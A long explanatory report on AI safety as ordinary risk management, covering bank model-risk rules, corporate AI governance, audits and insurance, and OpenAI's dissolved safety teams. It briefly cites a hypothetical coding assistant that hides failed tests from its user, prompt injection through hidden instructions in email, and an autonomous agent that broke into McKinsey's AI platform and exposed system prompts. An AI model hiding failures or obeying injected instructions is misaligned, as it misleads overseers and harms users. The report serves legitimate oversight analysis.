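After launch, the bank advertises the loans on a price-comparison website, and different people start to apply. Defaults could take two years to reveal a problem, so many banks also watch the mix of applicants. A common measure is the population stability index. It compares the share of applicants expected in each risk band (e) with the actual share (a), and adds up the results:

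PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the low-risk share falls from 50% to 35%, the medium-risk share stays at 30% and the high-risk share rises from 20% to 35%. The index is then about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 is stable and anything over 0.25 is a serious shift. A value between the two means the bank should look more closely, even though no borrower has missed a payment yet.

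Finally, an internal auditor checks whether the validators and developers did what the bank's policy requires, generally without repeating their work. She finds that the car-loan department started using the model eight months ago without telling anyone. The model's arithmetic is still correct, but nobody has checked whether it works for car loans. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies warn that even a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk if people misuse it. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, partly to catch such unreported uses sooner.

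### Has it prevented losses?

Failures of model validation are easier to study than successes, because nobody can count the losses that banks avoided when a validator rejected a bad model. The best-known failure came less than a year after SR 11-7 was issued.

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for estimating how much a portfolio of credit derivatives might lose on a bad day. The new model roughly halved the estimate. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it should have. The portfolio, whose main trader the press called the "London Whale", went on to lose more than $6 billion.

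JPMorgan had a model review group separate from the traders. The task force found some evidence that the group rushed its review because the trading unit was exceeding its risk limits and wanted the new model quickly, and that the group may therefore have been more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws. The reviewers were formally independent but had too little influence for effective challenge. The traders chose the positions that led to the loss, but the model removed a warning that might have made managers stop them earlier.

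The statistical evidence on bank risk departments in general is better. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, including how senior and well paid the chief risk officer was. Companies that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. However, the data ends before SR 11-7 took effect, and the correlation may exist because cautious banks both hire strong risk officers and make safer loans. The study supports giving risk staff status and independence, but it doesn't show that validating models saves money.

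### April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

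The agencies loosened their position on independence. In 2011 they said validators should generally be people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. The new guidance still calls for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and warns about conflicts of interest between reporting lines. Under it, however, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank could reasonably read this as permission to move validators closer to the developers. The agencies are right that a separate department can do poor work, as JPMorgan's did. But Boeing's experience suggests that people who depend on the business for their pay and prospects may hesitate to be rigorous.

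The agencies also reduced the pressure to comply. On 17 April they announced that failure to follow the new guidance would not lead to supervisory criticism. *AI Model Risk Management Checklist* (2026) had warned on 1 April that banks with outdated procedures were "walking into exam findings". Examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

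The most important part of the guidance for AI is a footnote that excludes generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI (which takes actions) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Older machine-learning models, such as those that score loan applicants, remain covered. For tools the guidance doesn't cover, the agencies told banks to rely on their general risk management. They also promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

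Chris Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to face the risks. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, advised them to run their riskiest AI systems through their existing model checks and skip the new committee and "eighteen months of consultants". In July Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter oversight of low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026). Patrick Harker (2026), who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thought examiners already had some of the tools they needed, as he wrote in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*.

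State regulators published a guide for their own examiners before the OCC did. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group released questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, but most of the largest are national banks, which the OCC supervises.

### The OCC's six pillars

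The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the federal framework on 4 November. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI, so the title covers ordinary chatbots as well as more powerful systems. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC says it drafted the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

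The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle customers' complaints about card payments and to pay refunds of up to $200. An examiner might look at it like this:

| Pillar | What it covers | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | It may refund up to $200 and read card records, but may not change a customer's address |
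| Risk | The consequences if its output or action is wrong | One bad refund is cheap, but the agent makes thousands a day |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | A clerk approves any refund to a newly opened account |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who answers for it | A named manager sees daily totals and unusual cases |
| Resilience | Detecting and containing failures while the bank keeps working | Staff can switch the agent off and handle complaints by hand |
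| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testers try to trick it into paying, and auditors read its records |

The clerk in the table is a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens. The manager is a "human on the loop", who watches and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that on-the-loop oversight requires the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. A manager who sees the totals only at six in the evening lacks that ability, because a mistake could have been running since nine in the morning.

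The same summary includes details that would be out of place in a document about credit scores. Banks may need to plan for outside AI agents that contact them through ordinary channels, such as a customer's AI assistant filing a complaint. They may also treat an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit, since anyone who takes control of the agent can do whatever it is allowed to do.

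### The simple agent and the advanced drafting tool

The OCC suggests that banks classify AI uses less by technical sophistication than by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the AI and how closely people oversee it. In the framework's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

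An error can do more damage when a program acts on its own output than when a person reviews that output first. For example, a bank might use a program that pays suppliers whenever an invoice matches an order. If a faulty update made it pay 3,000 invoices of $2,000 each twice, the bank would overpay suppliers by $6 million before anyone noticed. A language model that drafts memos might invent a regulation, but the lawyer who reads the memo has a chance to catch the mistake before the bank acts on it.

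The example also shows a limit of the April guidance, which excludes fixed, rule-based software from its definition of a model. Model risk management would therefore not have covered the payment program, though other controls on payments should apply to it. An examiner who starts from the consequences has a reason to look at both systems, whatever their technology.

Human oversight is a less reliable basis for classification. A lawyer who has read 200 accurate memos may read the next one quickly, much as NASA's engineers grew used to damaged O-rings. The bank will still record her as reviewing every draft and keep the tool in a low tier, so it would need to test now and then whether its reviewers still catch mistakes.

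### Old categories, new failures

Examiners are to treat AI as creating or changing risks in banks' existing categories, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. Banks don't have to define a separate "risk appetite" for AI (the amount of AI risk they are willing to accept), although a board may choose to, according to Morrison Foerster's summary.

Most of the sixteen components, such as privacy, cybersecurity and internal audit, are controls that banks had before AI, and a new payments system would involve nearly all of them too. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence that AI needs separate treatment.

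April's exclusion is stronger evidence. The validators of the credit-scoring model could compare its predictions with actual defaults, study its design, and expect it to stay the same until the bank changed it. A bank that rents a language model to answer customers' questions has no outcome as simple as a default to count. It may know little about how the developer trained the model, and an update could change the answers overnight. Meghji says the old framework has trouble with variable outputs, models the bank didn't train and continuous updates by vendors. He still prefers to extend it, by recording each gap and adding a control to compensate. The OCC's approach is similar but more tentative. According to Morrison Foerster, the agency thinks that certain principles of model risk management may be instructive for these systems, and that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence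 of their checks to each use.

Banks are thus classifying AI risk as model risk and assigning it to their model risk teams before they have settled how to assess it. This could work if the validators learn the new methods or the banks hire people who know them. A validator trained in credit statistics may not know how to test whether a hidden instruction in an email can hijack an AI agent.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* raises a problem that better-trained validators alone would not solve. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator, but AI agents can work in networks where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a flawed decision spreads. If five agents process a mortgage application in turn, each with an independent 1% error rate, and no later agent catches the mistakes, about 5% of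 applications go wrong (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049). Five validators could each approve an agent that is 99% accurate without any of them being responsible for the combined error rate.

Using the same model in many places creates a related danger. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), at the London School of Economics, warns against overly broad categories, recalling that in the early 2000s investors and regulators treated everything with an AAA credit rating as equally safe, from corporate bonds to complicated bundles of mortgage debt. Many of those bundles later failed together because their mortgages did. An operational-risk register that lists an AI agent's errors beside those of human clerks could mislead managers in the same way. Copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistake at once, while clerks tend to make different mistakes on different days.

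The agencies recognised this kind of problem in April, when they described assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate" as sound practice. The OCC's framework for generative and agentic systems only suggests linking AI risks to the bank's wider risk management, and explicitly does not require banks to add them up. A bank that uses one vendor's model for lending, fraud detection and customer service could record the risks under three headings, with no one responsible for working out how a single bad update would affect all three. NASA made a comparable mistake when it had Boeing analyse hazards within each part of the shuttle but not across the whole vehicle. A bank can avoid this without declaring AI a separate category, but it has to make someone responsible for assessing risks across categories.

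### Examiners with less time and less power

The framework gives examiners more to ask about but places no new duties on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably read it anyway, because lawyers are already advising them that it shows what examiners may consider.

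Its effect will depend on the examiners, whose role the OCC has been narrowing. In September Jonathan Gould, the head of the agency, said he was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The agency has also restricted when they may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, examiners must now tailor these demands to financial risk.

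The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked federal regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports the senator's warning that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with threats from AI. Supporters of the limits can reply that examiners used to spend too much time on paperwork that had little to do with a bank's soundness. That may be true, but a problem with an AI agent, such as an incomplete list of its permissions, could look like a paperwork issue until someone misuses one of those permissions and the bank loses money.

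### Whose losses count

The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which in practice means the bank's own losses and legal trouble. Customers get some protection because a lending model that discriminates can break the law, which makes it a risk to the bank. At a symposium covered by the ABA Banking Journal, officials from four federal agencies also said that a bank is responsible for the AI it buys.

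People who never deal with the bank get much less protection. If an AI developer releases a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, no bank's validator has any reason to record it. Even if the criminals attack the bank itself, its cybersecurity staff handle the attack rather than its validators, because the bank was not using the model.

A bank also controls only its own use of a model. Its validators can refuse to let the lending department use a language model, and a large bank might persuade the vendor to answer more questions, but the developer can still sell the same model to everyone else.

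## AI governance in ordinary companies

Most companies that use AI are deployers, meaning they use a system made by another organisation. They include hospitals, schools and bakery chains. If AI safety is turning into ordinary risk management, these companies should have people who check AI tools before staff rely on them and can switch them off. Companies usually call this work AI governance.

### The factory-gate argument

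Emile Delcourt, who works in cybersecurity at a software company, wrote the 2026 essay *Don't just aim for frontier labs* for AI safety specialists who assume they can be useful only at an AI developer. He calls this assumption the "factory-gate fallacy", the belief that safety work ends when a product leaves its maker. According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI Safety Talent Should Be Distributed, Not Just in Frontier Labs*, he instead sees safety as a changing relationship between a system and its surroundings, so nobody can manufacture it in advance.

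Suppose a hospital licenses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The developer has tested it on medical text, and it does well. After a few months the nurses, who are short of time, start using the summaries to decide which patients to see first, although the summaries leave out symptoms that matter for that decision. The developer can't see the change, because each request still looks like a request for a summary. Someone at the hospital could notice it if they knew what to look for.

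Delcourt relies on two safety theorists to explain cases like this. Nancy Leveson holds that accidents in complex systems come from poorly controlled interactions between the parts, which fully exist only once the system is running. Jens Rasmussen argued that organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards the edge of what is safe without anybody deciding to, much as Vaughan described at NASA. Delcourt also draws on research on financial networks, in which dense connections absorb small shocks but spread large ones. Companies that rent the same model are connected in this way.

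His main evidence is that rules or standards in nine industries, including cybersecurity, aviation, car making, medicines, nuclear power, banking and food, already give safety duties to operators as well as manufacturers. Every food processor, for example, analyses its own hazards, even if its suppliers have carefully analysed theirs. In cloud computing, the provider secures the data centre and the customer secures what it puts there. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, likewise calls the security of AI agents a responsibility that developers share with deployers and users, though its members have an obvious interest in sharing it.

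Delcourt would scale staffing to the number of people an AI system affects each week. Below 1,000, he thinks one part-time owner with the authority to halt the system is enough. Between 1,000 and a million, he wants full-time staff and the three lines of defense that banks use. Above a million, he wants those lines to be fully independent of one another.

The choice of industries weakens the argument. It is unsurprising that operators in all nine have duties, because these industries can do enough damage for governments or customers to impose them. Companies also rely on spreadsheets, which cause expensive mistakes, as JPMorgan found, yet hardly any company employs a safety officer for them. A hospital's triage tool is closer to an aircraft in the harm it can do, but a tool that drafts social media posts is closer to a spreadsheet. Delcourt partly concedes this with the sliding scale.

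Companies could also object that they already have a department for governance, risk and compliance. Delcourt agrees that this department is a good place for the work to start, but insists that its staff learn about AI, since a team that can't reason about AI will soon be unable to do its job. On this view, AI safety would remain a distinct body of knowledge, though most companies would no longer have a separate organisation for it.

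There may be too few people with that knowledge. Delcourt replies that the field is short of paid posts rather than people, since its main training programmes turn away most applicants. MATS, for example, accepts roughly 4–7%. But a low acceptance rate doesn't show how many of those applicants could do the work well. These programmes also mostly train researchers, while a hospital needs someone who can test a triage tool and persuade busy ward staff to change their habits.

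Delcourt concedes the most on catastrophic misuse. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, careful staff at even a thousand companies that deploy it won't prevent this, because the person misusing the model doesn't work with them. He accepts that developers have to do the work of preventing such misuse, along with research that needs access to a model's internal workings.

His essay therefore supports building competence at the companies that deploy AI, but it doesn't show that a specialist field is unnecessary. Airlines have safety managers, yet Boeing, the FAA and the NTSB still employ their own specialists. If every large deployer hired someone to test its AI systems, demand would grow for people to develop the tests and teach others how to use them.

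### Who answered the surveys

Delcourt thinks this spread has begun and cites a survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) reported that 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance, including close to 90% of those already using AI and 30% of those that were not.

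These figures probably exaggerate how common AI governance is. The IAPP surveyed its own members in April and May 2024, and a little over 670 people in 45 countries answered (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024, *Privacy Governance Report 2024*). Members of a privacy association usually work for employers that already pay for compliance with data rules, and members interested in AI may have been more willing to finish a 78-question survey. Only 8% of respondents worked for organisations with fewer than 100 employees, although most businesses are that small. The IAPP also counted people rather than companies, so colleagues could have reported on the same employer. However, the answers are more than two years old, and the true share may have risen since. The IAPP's next survey, described in its *Organizational Digital Governance Report*, again went to its members.

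Broader British surveys give much lower numbers. Technopolis Group helped survey 3,500 businesses for the government in early 2025 and found that 16% used AI, while 80% neither used it nor planned to. Use has since grown, at least among larger firms. CMS's *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026) cites official statistics showing that, among businesses with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026.

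The government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of those had cyber security measures for its risks. That is about 7% of all businesses. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, adds that a third of the businesses interested in AI had no plans for such measures. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the IAPP's 77%, because cyber security is only one part of AI governance and a business still considering AI has little to secure. Still, a gap this wide suggests that AI governance is common in large companies with privacy departments and rare in small ones.

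### Privacy officers and lawyers

The IAPP survey is more useful for showing who does the work. Privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of cases, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, and ethics and compliance teams in 6%, or half in total. IT departments had it in 17% and security teams in 5%. Surveying privacy professionals presumably raised the privacy share, but that would not explain why so few respondents named the security team.

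Companies are thus mostly absorbing AI governance into existing departments. Among the chief privacy officers surveyed, 69% had gained responsibility for it. This has practical advantages, because a privacy team can add questions about AI to its existing procedure for assessing new software. The lawyers who run that procedure know what the law requires, but they are less likely to know how to test whether a chatbot can be tricked into revealing another customer's address.

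Privacy teams are also short of people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Teams Face Staffing Shortages and Budget Constraints, ISACA Warns* describes a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals by ISACA, another professional association. ISACA found that the median team shrank from eight people to five in a year, that technical posts were harder hit than legal ones, and that 43% of respondents considered their budget too small.

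In the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient and 18% called it sufficient. Department heads often want more money, which may explain some of the dissatisfaction, but 62% were satisfied where the budget exceeded $5 million, which suggests that the complaint isn't just a habit. About half of the respondents said their organisation's poor understanding of AI hindered the work, while only 27% blamed poor integration with the rest of its risk management.

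The survey did not establish whether these teams can stop an AI system from going into use, but some of the companies it profiled described their arrangements:

- **Mastercard** has a core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists, which screens AI projects as part of the company's general risk process. A council of senior leaders reviews anything that may be high-risk. The team and the council advise departments on what to change, which is weaker than a veto.
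- **TELUS**, a Canadian telecoms company, lets employees from any department join a "Purple Team" that attacks new AI tools and works out how to fix the weaknesses it finds. The company says it does not release a tool until the tests have shown it to be safe.

Both companies were describing their own practices and had years of experience with data rules before they took on AI, so they are likely to be among the better cases. TELUS is also unusual in making release depend on a technical test rather than a completed form.

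### What the rules and standards ask for

Suppose the bakery chain buys AI software to rank job applicants. Three documents could affect how the chain and its supplier manage the risk. The American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, came out in December 2023. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets separate duties for the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Ranking job applicants counts as high-risk, as do scoring loan applications and some uses in health care and education.

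| Rules or standard | Who acts | What they do about the hiring software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Any organisation that chooses to | Name who is responsible, describe the use and the people it affects, measure the risks, then decide whether to go ahead | Nobody, unless a customer insists |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that wants the certificate | Keep an AI policy, assess the effects on applicants, audit its own procedures and correct failures | A certification body that the organisation pays |
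| AI Act, Article 17 | The supplier | Run a quality management system that covers design, testing, data, risk and incidents | For hiring software, the supplier itself, though authorities can investigate |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The bakery | Follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch how the system performs and keep its logs | Public authorities |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends handling AI alongside other risks such as cyber security and privacy, which would make AI safety part of ordinary risk management. It also recommends that people who did not build a system help assess it, and that someone be responsible for switching it off if it does not work as intended. But the framework is voluntary and does not define how much risk is acceptable. Two bakeries could both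 follow it, find that their hiring software ranks older applicants lower, and reach opposite decisions about whether to use it.

ISO/IEC 42001 has much the same structure as ISO 9001 and the same limitation. A company could earn a certificate by showing that it has a sound procedure for assessing hiring software, without the auditor ever submitting a made-up application to see how the software ranks it. ISO 9001's mixed record suggests that some companies will get the AI certificate and change little.

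Article 17 of the EU AI Act comes closest to making AI safety a branch of quality control by law. It lists thirteen things that a supplier's quality management system must cover, including procedures for "quality control and quality assurance", tests before, during and after development, and the division of responsibility among managers and staff. Companies that already run a quality management system under other EU product laws may add the AI requirements to it. Banks can meet most of Article 17 by following their existing rules on internal governance, but they must still meet the Act's AI-specific requirements for managing risk, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents.

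The bakery's duties under Article 26 are lighter. The person who oversees the software must have the competence, training and authority to do so, which is close to what Delcourt wants. If the bakery has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or basic rights, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the software. If the bakery sold the software under its own name, it would become a provider under Article 25 and take on the heavier duties as well.

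None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The main ones were due in August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. The delay gives European standards bodies time to finish the detailed standards that suppliers need, including one for Article 17. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate won't be enough for Article 17, because the ISO standard lets each organisation set its own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to other people. The delay also lets a deployer in 2026 put off hiring the competent person without breaking the Act's high-risk rules.

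### Auditors and insurers

Customers can demand evidence before regulators do. American companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the seller's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. The accountant might pick 25 people who left the company last year and check that each lost access to its systems on time. This is good evidence that the company follows its own rules, but poor evidence of how an AI agent will behave, because an agent with perfectly managed passwords could still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's email.

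The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offers SOC 2 examinations together with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents designed by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the pairing as combining established audit practice with technical testing, with new tests every quarter. Quarterly testing suits AI better than an annual audit, but an agent that changes the day after a test could still run untested for almost three months.

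Desai welcomes the arrangement but warns that better methods don't make an assessor independent. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then reports favourably on them. She also points out that a customer may take a report on a few controls as approval of the whole system. Her own firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but Boeing's delegated inspectors are a good reason to take her concern seriously. The same question of independence arises for the outside auditors AI developers have agreed to hire.

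Insurers have a stronger reason than most auditors to find out whether an AI system works, because they pay when it doesn't. So far many have tried to limit what they might owe. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators to approve policies that exclude AI. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to remove generative AI from general liability cover. A few specialists do sell cover for AI. Armilla's policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, and AIUC offers insurance alongside its certificate.

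Insurers have reason to be cautious when customers share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 because of its AI agent. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 claims, so a year with more than 130 would be very rare. But if all the companies use the same model and one bad update causes the loss everywhere, the insurer faces 10,000 claims totaling $1 billion. Checking each customer's controls separately would not reveal this risk.

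Unlike a certification body paid by the company it certifies, an insurer that also writes the safety standard, as AIUC does, can lose money when a certified agent fails, so it has a reason to make the standard strict. But it also wants to sell certificates, so the strength of that incentive depends on how much of its own money is at stake. If the market grows, insurers could push deployers to do real testing sooner than the AI Act will. For now, a company whose policy excludes AI may simply carry the risk itself.

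### Policies without monitoring

Surveys suggest that companies are setting up formal AI governance faster than they are putting it into practice. Cisco (2026) surveyed more than 5,200 technology and security professionals with privacy duties in 12 markets. Three-quarters said their organisation had a dedicated AI governance body, but only 12% called it mature, according to ITPro's *AI is "forcing a fundamental shift" in data privacy and governance*. O'Bannon (2026), in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, reported that only 27% of organisations were ready for an AI audit. EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and also found that processes and controls were falling behind deployment.

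A company that bans staff from pasting customer records into a chatbot needs a way to find out whether they do it anyway. In a survey for OneTrust, which sells governance software, 35% of respondents said monitoring tools gave them a complete view of how their organisation used AI, and 27% said they had a partial view. Another 21% relied on policies without active monitoring, and 11% had little or no visibility. PPC Land's *Most companies run GenAI, almost none can control it, report finds* gives these figures, but its headline overstates them, since more than a third of respondents claimed a complete view.

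Several of these surveys come from companies that sell ways to close the gap they report, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It is more believable that the gap exists, because respondents were often rating their own employer's work and had some reason to be generous.

The gap matters more as AI systems start to act on their own. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The companies most likely to have a governance committee are therefore also the most likely to be giving AI more freedom to act.

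Incident figures are harder to interpret. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* (2026) reports that 80% of organisations had at least one security or AI-related incident in a year. That category is broad enough that it might include a stolen password, and Kiteworks may benefit from a high figure because it sells data security products.

In February 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform in less than two hours and exposed 46.5 million chat messages, according to Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026). It used SQL injection, a decades-old technique in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. Security teams routinely test for this flaw, so McKinsey could have prevented the break-in with existing methods. The agent also exposed 95 system prompts, the standing instructions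 that guide an AI system's behavior. An attacker able to rewrite such prompts could change the advice that thousands of employees receive without altering any other software, a risk that few traditional security checklists cover.

Companies stop using AI systems, but often after customers have already used them. Delcourt cites a 2026 survey of 2,527 business decision-makers by Sinch, which sells customer-messaging software. Of the organisations using AI agents to communicate with customers, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back. The share was 81% among those with the most mature governance, and Delcourt infers that better-equipped companies notice failures that others miss. Another possible explanation is that these companies run more agents. If each agent independently had a one in five chance of being withdrawn, a company with six would have a 74% chance of withdrawing at least one, and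 a company with eight would have an 83% chance. Researchers would need to know how many agents each company ran and how it discovered problems to tell the two explanations apart.

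## Safety teams at AI developers

A hospital can refuse to use an AI model, but usually only the developer can retrain it or keep it off the market. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has broken up three specialist teams since 2024 and moved their members or their work into other departments. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of a model that had done badly in safety tests, so the company could still stop a launch after closing those teams.

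### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher.

Developers usually correct a model by having people judge its answers, which works only if the people can recognise a bad one. A programmer can see that a ten-line program is wrong but may miss a flaw in a million lines. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weak model, about as capable as 2019's GPT-2, took the place of the human judges. It labelled the answers to a set of language tasks, and the team trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. They also encouraged GPT-4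 to keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with a label. GPT-4 then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, better than the weak model but worse than it could have done with correct labels. A product team would have had little reason to run this experiment, because customers in 2023 were not complaining about models too capable for people to supervise.

On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI confirmed on 17 May that it had dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote on X that day that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. NASA's safety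 staff had a similar problem when their budget came from the shuttle programme.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving, and OpenAI divided his staff among other teams. He left mainly to publish more freely and to avoid the bias that comes from working for a developer. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

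A month earlier, on 25 September, chief executive Sam Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, who had argued in 2021 for borrowing the safety practices of other engineering professions. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had closed this team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist", and *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reports that he still expects to work in that job on making sure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

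The exact date of the closure is uncertain. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) gives it as Wednesday 11 February, but Platformer wrote that the closure had happened "in recent weeks", so 11 February is probably just the day the news came out.

It is also unclear how much this team had to do with safety. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), a TechCrunch article, described its purpose as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Ftrain quotes a different version of the article's opening, which describes a team that explained the company's mission to the public and to its own staff. The second description is closer to Platformer's, and seven people would be a very small team for the work described in the first. OpenAI probably lost much less technical safety work by closing Mission Alignment than by closing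 Superalignment, which newspapers often list as its predecessor.

### OpenAI's reasons

When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. A spokesperson said reorganisations like the closing of Mission Alignment were routine for a fast-moving company. According to Çıtak, OpenAI was spreading safety and mission work across its research and product departments.

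OpenAI's history gives this policy some support. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI's alignment researchers later applied it to language models. In 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method went into ChatGPT and became a standard part of building a language model, and it could not have protected users if it had stayed inside a safety team.

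But specialists developed the method before the product teams adopted it. A company that moves all its alignment researchers into product work could run out of new methods for those teams to adopt. Superalignment's experiment with weak supervisors was early research of this kind, still years from being useful.

Moving the researchers also changes who manages them. Suppose an alignment researcher joins the team building a coding assistant and finds that the assistant sometimes hides failed tests from the user. She is well placed to fix the problem because she works beside the people who train the assistant. But if she and her teammates disagree about whether to delay the launch, she may have to appeal to a manager whose success depends on launching. The Rogers Commission found the same arrangement among the quality staff at NASA's Marshall centre, and Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group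 moved closer to it in 2014.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance staff in 2024, told Fortune that August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence there remained. He said people had been giving up individually rather than leaving in an organised protest. Rosie Campbell, who had worked under Brundage, left in November and told colleagues that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her.

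These objections deserve weight because the people making them had worked at the company, and several gave up valuable jobs. But these critics are a biased sample. Satisfied employees had no reason to write about the new arrangement, and Leike soon joined a competitor. Other critics may have kept quiet, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it.

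OpenAI still had a large safety staff in a separate unit called Safety Systems. Lilian Weng, who led the unit, said when she left in November 2024 that it had more than 80 scientists, engineers and policy experts. It works on models that OpenAI has released or is about to release. OpenAI therefore kept the specialists closest to its products and dispersed those who worked on more distant problems, roughly as one would expect from Christiano's distinction between commercial and civilisational failures.

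### The release OpenAI cancelled

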